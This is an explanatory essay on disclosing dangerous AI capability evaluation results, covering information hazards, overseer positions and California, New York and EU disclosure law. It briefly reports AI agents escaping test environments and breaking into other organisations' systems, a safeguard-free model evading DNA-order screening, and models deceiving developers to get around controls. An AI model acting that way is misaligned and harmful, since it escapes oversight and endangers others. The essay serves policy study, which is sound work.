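# Publishing or withholding information about dangerous AI capabilities: how public-interest overseers can decide

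## What the dispute is about

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a new model comes out, these companies and some outside organisations test whether it could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, or could act dangerously on its own. The public has good reason to want the information these tests produce, but some of it would also help an attacker. Public-interest overseers, which are independent of companies and government and examine developers on the public's behalf, disagree about who should have access to it. Many safety organisations want to restrict some findings, and the models themselves, to a few trusted parties, while many civil-rights groups, academics and open-source advocates want public audits and models that anyone can download.

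SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, faced this problem in mid-2026 when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff worked without the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions and also had access to a "railfree" variant without trained refusals. One task was to design genetic sequences that evade the software DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. The railfree variant found a way past one commercial screening tool in the large majority of attempts, while the safeguarded version refused the task. The method was already known, and SecureBio thought a malicious actor would find it inconvenient. SecureBio's biologists also judged that the railfree variant gave "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, meaning work that could serve medicine or weapons, though a human still had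 to supply judgement.

In its public summary, SecureBio reported that the model had succeeded and roughly how often, but did not name the method or the screening tool. The dispute is about who should get those details. The toolmaker could use them to fix its product, and another evaluator could use them to check SecureBio's work. A civil-rights group that doubts OpenAI's safeguards might reasonably ask to see the evidence, but someone planning to order dangerous DNA could also use the details.

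### Models, tests and system cards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model drops out of the category as newer ones overtake it.

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A company usually keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send in questions over the internet, so it can put protections around the model as well as inside it. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without those outside protections, and can also retrain it to stop refusing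 requests.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm or can itself act dangerously. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways. Its staff asked the model hard questions, including a set on niche biology that only a handful of specialists worldwide know. The model scored 68% on that set, about nine points above OpenAI's previous flagship. Staff also gave it multi-step jobs to do with software tools, like the screening task, and SecureBio's scientists talked to it at length about their own fields. Ordinary customers use the model with safeguards, but evaluators ask for versions without them to learn what the model could do if somebody got around them.

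A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes about a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into helping with something it should refuse) and the company's own risk ratings, which are "High" for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. The developer writes the card and decides what goes into it. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders relying on published material often can't tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard to address this. They argue that before people can trust the developer, they need to know what an evaluation tests, how the testers ran it and how the results affected decisions.

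### Seven kinds of capability information

A demand to publish "the results" can mean at least seven different things, and people on the two sides of the dispute may well have different ones in mind.

| Kind of information | What it looks like in the GPT-5.6 Sol case |
|---|---|
| The bare fact that a capability exists | The railfree variant can get past a DNA-screening tool |
| The score | 68% on the niche-biology questions |
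| The test method | The questions, tools, settings and scoring rules |
| The techniques that drew the capability out ("elicitation") | The software around the model, any extra training, the removal of refusals |
| Transcripts with dangerous content | The genetic sequences the model designed; its analysis of which viral mutations have pandemic potential |
| Weaknesses of the safeguards | The share of high-risk prompts that the released model answered, or the prompts themselves |
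| The weights | The file of numbers |

Most of the rows adapt the breakdown in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the frontier developers' industry body. The brief covers only information that comes out of evaluations, so the weights are an addition to it. (The Forum goes on to propose who should see which evaluation information, which is a question of sorting rules and comes later.)

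Even within one row, the level of detail greatly affects how risky information is to publish. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts after its limited release, while the best models refuse more than 90%, and it published both figures. Publishing these figures reveals that the safeguard is weak, but publishing a list of the prompts that got through would also show people how to get past it.

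Information in one row can also reveal information in another. When SecureBio described the method of evading the screening tool as already known, it signaled to careful readers that they might find the method by searching the literature. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, takes maximum transparency as its default, but for jailbreak work it recommends that evaluators consider what a reader could infer from the details they share.

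Published test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then show only that a model was trained on the answers. The AAIMES Network therefore advises evaluators to withhold a large part of each test set, even if the questions are harmless.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the dispute much of its vocabulary. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, however harmful. Because it includes possible spread, a transcript on a locked server is already a hazard if someone might steal or leak it.

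Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb could be enough for a capable physicist, and merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to try to repeat it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. An attacker has many options and doesn't know which are worth pursuing, so a published warning narrows the search.

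Dangerous transcripts are mostly data hazards. The fact that a capability exists can itself be an idea hazard, so publishing only that fact isn't automatically safe. SecureBio's mention of a known method is in principle an attention hazard, though a mild one if the method is as awkward to use as SecureBio thought.

Two cautions in Bostrom's paper get less use than its definitions. He says explicitly that he catalogues harms without weighing them against the benefits of the same information, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it. He also warns that clumsy suppression backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort to hide an idea learns that it is probably valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. Blacking out a paragraph in an evaluation report likewise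 shows readers where the sensitive information is.

### Danger, commerce and embarrassment

Bostrom's category of "information hazard" is much wider than what most people in the AI debate mean by the phrase. It includes the "enemy hazard", where information strengthens an adversary, but also the "intellectual property hazard", where a rival firm gets hold of a company's know-how, and the "embarrassment hazard", where disclosure hurts someone's feelings or reputation. So a company that withholds a finding as an "information hazard" has not explained who is in danger. The narrower term *hazardous capability information* covers only information about what a model can do, or about how someone found that out, and only if releasing it could itself help someone cause harm.

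The three reasons for secrecy deserve very different treatment. The public itself could accept secrecy that protects it from danger. Secrecy that protects commercial value serves the company's interest, which is often legitimate. Brundage and colleagues argue for much deeper outside scrutiny but agree that many details should stay confidential. They point to financial auditors, who routinely read a company's secrets and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on.

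Avoiding embarrassment is the weakest reason to withhold information, though it has some merit. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent once the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. That is a decent argument for letting evaluators draft and argue in private, but it does little to justify withholding their conclusions.

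Under its rules for its own work, SecureBio withholds material that is hazardous or protected intellectual property. It lets developers read a report in advance to identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to cut results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

The reasons are harder to separate in practice, because one number can fall under all of them. From the 66% refusal rate, an attacker can learn that the safeguards sometimes fail, and competitors can learn something about OpenAI's filters. The figure also makes OpenAI look worse than its peers. METR (2026), another independent evaluator, tested the same model under a standard non-disclosure agreement and disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. This doesn't show that OpenAI cut anything to protect its image. But lawyers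 check for trade secrets and communications staff generally look after a company's reputation, so a reader who knows only that both had to approve the post cannot tell why any given detail is missing.

### Tripartism and its information condition

Long before any of this, two scholars of regulation worked out why outsiders should see what regulators see. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, start from an awkward fact about inspectors and firms: the conditions that let them cooperate, such as repeated contact between the same few people, are also the conditions under which the firm can win the inspector over ("capture") or bribe him. Their remedy, tripartism, brings in a public-interest group as a third player. It has three conditions:

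1. The group "and all its members" get access to all the information that is available to the regulator.
2. The group has a seat at the negotiating table when the firm and the regulator make deals.
3. The group has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the regulatory statute.

Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting, receives the inspection report and later correspondence, and can pursue enforcement if the inspector won't.

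The first condition matters more than it might seem to. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an example from John Scholz in which a factory either complies in good faith or cheats, and a regulator is either flexible or tough. With a compliant factory, flexibility removes 100 tons of sulphur from the air each year and toughness removes 125. With a cheating factory, flexibility removes 50 and toughness 75. Suppose a group shares the regulator's aims but can't see what the factory is doing, and thinks it compliant with probability *p*. The group expects toughness to remove 75 + 50*p* tons and flexibility 50 + 50*p*, so toughness is better by 25 tons whatever the value of *p*. A group that can see what the factory is doing has a better strategy over repeated dealings, which is to cooperate for as long as the factory does and punish it when it cheats. Groups denied the facts will therefore tend, reasonably,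 to be combative.

This is theory, as Ayres and Braithwaite admit. One of the few empirical studies they discuss, by Scholz, found that labour involvement was associated with *less* effective safety enforcement across 34 American states. They reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which is very different from taking part in negotiations, and that bad enforcement may have caused the complaints.

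The first condition is harder to meet for hazardous capability information than for the findings of a factory inspection. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine posting the results of safety negotiations on the workplace notice board. Posting a report about an unguarded saw doesn't help anyone hurt the workers, but posting a transcript with a working method for evading DNA screening would give readers a way to cause harm. Sharing that transcript with all hundred thousand members of a civil-rights organisation would amount to publishing it.

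The obvious solution is to show such material only to the group's representative, under a promise of confidentiality, but this makes it harder for the group's members to check on her. A firm can capture the representative just as it can capture the inspector, and anyone appointed to watch her could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the position contestable, so that a representative who is too lenient with the firm risks a challenge from inside the group or from a rival group. Challengers would need to know what she agreed to, which confidentiality could prevent.

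Contestability leaves some room for withholding, because it demands less disclosure than the first condition does. It requires only that information about regulatory *deals* circulate widely. Ayres and Braithwaite even accept confidential side discussions, provided that the parties eventually present the agreements for everyone to discuss openly. A deal that lets a developer release a model on condition that certain filters stay on can be published in full without any dangerous transcripts. The exception would have to cover danger alone, though. Commercial value and embarrassment are the firm's own interests, and a group that sees only what the firm is comfortable showing has to guess at *p* again. Even with a narrow exception, members would have only their representative's word for how bad the withheld finding was, which they need to know to judge whether the filters were a good bargain.

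## What each group of overseers wants, and why

What a public-interest group asks to see as the third party in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme will depend on its aims. A biosecurity institute worries mostly about what an attacker could learn from a disclosure, and a civil-liberties group about what a company or government could get away with without outside scrutiny. Academics want to check results, and open-source developers want the models themselves.

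### Biosecurity and the case for restriction

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed detailed restrictions on access to AI tools built for biology. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) sorts these tools by risk and gives criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them. Someone using a low-risk tool, such as one that predicts which proteins interact, might face no checks. For a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, users might have to document their project and work under an institution's oversight. Jaime Yassif of NTI also wants safeguards that users can't easily remove, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of the most powerful biological models.

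The case for caution starts from the fact that nobody can recall a finding or a model once people have copied it, while a developer that withholds one this year can still publish it next year. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can also add a filter or cut off a user when a new kind of misuse turns up. NTI adds that managed access provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. Nobody can monitor how a copy is used on a private machine.

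An attacker also needs to succeed only once. Suppose that one in a million people who download a model would both want to cause a catastrophe with it and be able to. The chance of at least one such person is about 0.1% among a thousand users and about 63% among a million. A news story about a working method can make this worse by drawing attention to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

 

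The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and the arithmetic depends heavily on it. The true figure should count only people who would succeed with the model and fail without it. If a textbook, a search engine or a rival's model would have served them equally well, the release adds no danger. The harm a release adds is called its marginal risk, and it can't be calculated from the number of downloads alone.

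Restriction also does little to prevent misuse by people who keep their access. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice analysis, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. The AAIMES Network lists governments among the trusted actors who may receive sensitive test results, but civil-liberties groups think governments themselves need watching. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Congress that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). Reserving dangerous models for companies and security agencies could therefore reassure a biosecurity institute but alarm a civil-liberties group.

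### Civil-rights groups and the right to contest

A case from Idaho shows why rights groups distrust secrecy. In the early 2010s the state used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many of them lost support. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the formula worked, officials called it a trade secret, so claimants had no way to challenge how their budgets were calculated. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula, and experts found serious faults in the data behind it. In 2016 a federal judge held that the state had violated the claimants' right to due process.

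Rights groups have the same concern about frontier developers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), testified at a New York City Council hearing in October about harms that AI already causes. Representatives of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta also answered questions there under oath. By EPIC's account, none could quantify the likelihood of catastrophic risk or confirm that their company had liability insurance for it. Their answers weaken a developer's claim to be the right judge of which information is too dangerous to share, though they don't show that the risk is small.

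These groups don't dismiss danger altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, distinguishes real safety concerns from extinction claims that the institute calls unsubstantiated, and she points to established methods of risk assessment. On that view, a company that wants to keep something secret because it is dangerous should have to demonstrate the danger.

The groups also fear capture. In 2023 the US Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI, largely in private. Kak and Myers West, who direct AI Now, called them a stalling tactic that diverted the momentum for regulation into a "closed door industry-dominated process". Private audits raise a similar concern, because an evaluator who needs the developer's permission for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that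 there are many questions about the evaluation field's independence and the state of its science. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside the companies, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for the arrangement.

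Brundage and colleagues respond well to the demand that everything be public by pointing out that many of the confidential details take an expert to interpret. A benefits claimant would gain little from the raw transcript of a virology test. She needs to know how a system reached a decision about her, which seldom helps anyone build a weapon. The risk that companies will capture their auditors is a reason to change who picks and pays the auditors, which a legislature can do without publishing hazardous material. The public still has to be able to tell whether the experts did their job, and that takes more than a one-line verdict from an auditor.

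### Academics want to check the results

Academics describe the problem as one of replication. Holz's *Science* article, *Who checks what AI can do?*, discusses recent incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting the incidents, but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. In a 2026 commentary for *Fortune*, Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield object that the companies racing to build the most powerful systems also evaluate their safety, decide which failures matter and choose what to tell the public.

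Replicating a result takes more detail than a headline score. In an example from the AAIMES Network, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Readers also need to know the model's settings, the prompts and how the testers marked the answers, since any of these can change the score.

Academics also want freedom from the developer's control. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) complains that companies impose barriers on good-faith research on their platforms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "trust but verify", an approach in which companies would publish information to clear standards and outsiders would check it. The report also calls for legal protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbors" for third-party evaluators, which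 would protect people who test models in good faith from legal action or account bans.

Publishing everything needed to replicate the most dangerous tests could cause harm, because some biology and cybersecurity test sets contain questions with detailed answers about making weapons or carrying out attacks. For these sets, the AAIMES Network advises evaluators to explain how they built and validated the set, and perhaps to publish harmless synthetic examples. A second team could then repeat the test in private. This would satisfy the demand for replication, but if the developer chose the second team, it would not satisfy the demand for independence.

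### How little companies disclose about risks

Academics have also measured how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth a point. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power (34 indicators), the model itself (30), and its distribution and use (36). Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores, and doing so raised the average by nearly 10 points.

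The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They do report some clear cases of companies disclosing less, such as AI21 Labs no longer disclosing the computing power it used for training.

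Companies disclosed less about risks than about abilities, averaging 32% on the five risk indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60%, Google 20% and xAI 0%.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| The list of risks it considered | 9 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk evaluations done before release and published with it | 4 |
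| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| A risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce | 1 (IBM) |
| A safeguard evaluation that outsiders can reproduce | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial explanation. Good capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks could bring lawsuits.

The low figures for reproducibility could reflect caution as well as evasion. To earn that point, a company must publish its code and prompts, which the AAIMES Network tells evaluators to withhold for a biological-weapons test. Danger is a much weaker excuse for the third row of the table. Eight companies didn't name the firm that tested a model, although the name would give an attacker almost nothing. The scores describe flagship models from May 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect, so practice may have changed since. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report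 on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) casts doubt on this, reporting that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private channels.

### Open models, many eyes and concentrated power

In late July 2026 Nvidia and other large technology firms urged US policymakers not to ban open models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Part of their argument, in a letter quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), is that a broad community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and improve the safeguards. Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own position a few days later.

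The argument that many users will catch a model's flaws relies on the same arithmetic as the argument for restriction. If each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of spotting a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of them spots it is again about 63%. Open weights also let researchers study a model's internals and retrain it without asking permission, so a company can't shut out a critic. This gives academics much of the independence they want.

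An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but a defender has to develop a fix and get it to everyone who runs the model. People who have downloaded the weights can ignore the fix, and an attacker can deliberately keep an old copy. Having many people look for flaws therefore helps most with flaws that users want to repair, such as errors or security holes in their own products, and least with safeguards that malicious users want to remove.

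Advocates of open models also warn about concentrated power. If only a few companies are allowed to hold the strongest models, those companies gain influence over everyone who depends on them and over what outsiders can learn. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes this argument about the US government's unpublished rules for testing new models. Large companies had read the rules, but open-source developers largely had not.

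The concern is reasonable, but open weights alone don't resolve it. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it has a commercial stake in their spread. A company can also publish a model's weights while revealing little about the model's dangers. In the scores from Wan and colleagues, the five developers with open flagship models averaged 40% on risk disclosure, compared with about 28% for the other eight. Without IBM, the open developers' average drops to 25%. Meta and DeepSeek scored 20% each, and Alibaba scored zero.

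### Safety researchers who want more published

The picture of two camps fits weights better than it fits evidence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, the evaluator that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and is deeply worried about humans losing control of AI. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that third-party investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify, she thinks, and the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. She gives three reasons for making that evidence public:

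1. Companies learn from it. To adopt a rival's safety practice, a company needs enough detail to try it on its own systems. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share such detail in private, so they mostly learn about each other's work from public documents.
2. Outside scientists can take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than company employees do from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
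3. Readers can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Published evidence and methods make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

Cotra works in the evaluation field herself, and her third reason is close to AI Now's worry about capture. She also accepts limits on what evaluators can publish, since they have limited time and must work around redactions for intellectual property. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she can.

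A biosecurity specialist could accept most of this, because Cotra is writing about loss of control. The evidence there concerns things like how a company trains and monitors its models, which a reader can't use to make a pathogen. Some of it might still be hazardous, since a detailed account of a monitoring system could help someone evade that system. But the limits she discusses are mainly practical and commercial, so she doesn't settle how much an evaluator should withhold because of danger.

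Other safety organisations have asked for openness too. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which works largely on extreme risks, published *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper that calls for outside scrutiny because users, civil society and policymakers need trustworthy information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) faults company safety frameworks that lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. In September 2026 that institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund joined Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports in a letter asking Senate leaders for mandatory evaluations that are "substantive, transparent, and independent" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They did not specify who should see the results, which may partly explain why so many groups could sign.

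Several groups have also criticised secret testing rules. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish its testing framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that independent scholars can't check a secret process, which leaves room for suspicions of cronyism. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticises both the secrecy and the framework's exemption for open-weight models, which it describes as arguably the greatest risk. A group can consistently want testing rules to be public and model weights to be restricted.

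Some advocates of openness accept withholding some information. In Tech Policy Press, Jake Taylor calls for public, interpretable safety benchmarks, but he wants the US government to keep its classified process and add a public tier of evaluations. Wan and colleagues ask companies to disclose how they protect their weights from theft, but they limit the request to a level of detail that they believe would weaken security little, if at all.

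### Where the demands conflict

The table below lists what each group demands for each kind of information from the previous section, with two rows added at the top. No group has published a position on every row, so some entries are inferred from the groups' wider arguments.

| Information | Safety and biosecurity groups | Rights groups | Academics | Open-source advocates | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
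| Testing rules, and who tested on what terms | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish | Hardly any |
| How a system treats the people it affects | No objection | Publish, and explain to those affected | Publish, with data for research | Publish | Only apparent |
| The fact that a capability exists | Usually publish, sometimes after a delay | Publish | Publish | Publish | Small, mostly about timing |
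| Scores | Publish | Publish | Publish with settings and uncertainty | Publish | Small |
| Test methods | Publish an outline, restrict hazardous questions | Publish enough to challenge the conclusion | Share code and prompts | Share code and prompts | Real for hazardous tests |
| Elicitation techniques | Restrict where they help attackers | Little direct demand | Share for replication | Share so others can build defences | Real |
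| Dangerous transcripts | Restrict | Little demand for the hazardous content | Let some independent researchers see them | Little direct demand | Mostly about who gets access |
| Weaknesses of safeguards | Publish failure rates, send working attacks to the developer | Publish failures that affect people | Publish after responsible reporting | Publish so others can help fix them | Real, partly about timing |
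| Weights | Restrict for the most dangerous models | No single position | Provide deep access for research | Publish | Real |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because people use the word "transparency" for everything in the table. A rights group that demands a public audit usually wants material from the upper rows, while a biosecurity institute that resists publication is usually thinking of the lower rows. They could therefore see each other as opponents even if they agreed on most of a report about GPT-5.6 Sol.

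Safety and rights groups would have more trouble agreeing on who decides what is too hazardous to publish. A safety group may trust a developer and a government institute to label a transcript hazardous, but a rights group that has seen officials call a benefits formula a trade secret may doubt the label. Letting an independent person read the transcript could ease that disagreement. It is harder to compromise on releasing a model's weights. Anyone could then download and run the model, and weights can't be published in summary the way a dangerous finding can.

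## What the law makes public and what it lets be withheld

California and the European Union require frontier developers to publish some safety information and to send more to a public authority, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, the developer initially decides what to leave out of the public version, and outsiders have few ways to challenge that decision. The United States has no comparable federal statute. The federal government instead runs a voluntary testing programme, and has refused to publish its rules since August 2026.

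### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. The Act mainly addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

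A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months, but these are not made public.

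Under SB 53, developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted ground. A developer that redacts something must describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted material for five years. Readers should therefore at least learn what kind of reason the company claims, which readers of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

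However, the duty to explain redactions doesn't cover findings that a company leaves out of a summary. A transparency report only has to summarize the assessments and their results, and omitting an awkward finding from the summary doesn't count as redacting it. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a summary can be vague without being false.

Only California's Attorney General can sue under these provisions, for up to $1 million per violation. A rights group that suspects a company of citing "public safety" to hide a bad result can complain to the Attorney General, but it has no right under the Act to have a judge or an expert look at the original. The Act doesn't require a company to routinely send the unredacted framework to the Office of Emergency Services either. The company keeps it, and the five-year rule mainly ensures that it still exists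 if an investigator asks for it.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which passed them in early 2026. The amended Act largely reproduces California's rules on what large developers must publish and on what grounds they may redact it. It becomes binding in January 2027.

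The main differences from California's law concern the authority. Developers will report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days, and the reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can make rules and will publish annual reports. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, but as in California, only the Attorney General can bring a case. The office's power to make rules may be the most useful part for a public-interest overseer, because the office could in principle specify how much a developer has to say about each redaction. An overseer could press for such a rule during a public consultation without seeing anything hazardous.

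### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act makes little safety information public. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Every provider must publish a summary of its model's training data, and the Commission must publish a list of the models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The resulting information goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and officials must protect trade secrets and security interests when handling it.

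The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some public disclosure. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and then a Model Report for each new model, normally by the time of release. The AI Office gets both without redactions, except for any that national security law requires. Signatories also publish summaries of both, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

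So the European regulator sees much more than California's does, while the European public may see less. The Code doesn't require signatories to mark or explain what they removed from the public version, and it binds only companies that sign. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to satisfy the AI Office in some other way but have no duty to publish a safety summary.

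| | Published | Sent only to the authority | Grounds for withholding from the public | Who can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model with summaries of risk results | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Much as in California | Attorney General |
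| EU AI Act | Summary of training data; list of systemic-risk models | Technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents | Trade secrets and other confidential business information, public and national security | The Commission; people whose requests for documents it refuses |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where needed | Unredacted framework and Model Reports | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | As for the Act |

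### Incident reports and public-records laws

Public-records laws normally let anyone ask an agency for the documents it holds. SB 53 entirely exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, along with summaries of internal risks and reports that employees make under the Act's whistleblower rules. New York's amended Act has similar exemptions. However, starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. That report might show that four incidents happened without identifying whose models caused them.

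This exemption is much broader than it needs to be to prevent harm. An incident report may well contain a working attack that nobody should publish, but it will also contain the developer's name, the date, and what the company did afterwards, which an attacker could rarely use. Ordinary redaction would remove the attack and leave the rest public. A blanket exemption hides everything, and so protects the company from embarrassment, which isn't a valid reason under SB 53 for a company to redact the documents it publishes.

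The EU has no special exemption of this kind. Its general regulation on access to documents lets people request what the Commission holds, including incident reports and unredacted Model Reports. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It can also refuse on grounds of public security, and no public interest can override that refusal. Full Model Reports will probably stay confidential in most cases. But the Commission has to give a reason for refusing, and an applicant who disagrees can go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's courts.

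Some serious incidents never produce a report. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the known damage was to computer systems. State laws don't cover that incident, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), and Congress has passed no law on reporting such incidents. The EU Code fits this kind of incident better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

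The public still learned about the Hugging Face attack in detail, because OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August and the independent safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. No statute required either publication, and a company that preferred to say nothing might have faced little legal pressure to publish.

### A testing framework with secret rules

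On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Among other things, it gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold.

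The other was a voluntary framework that let developers ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order didn't mark this framework as classified, and it stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models.

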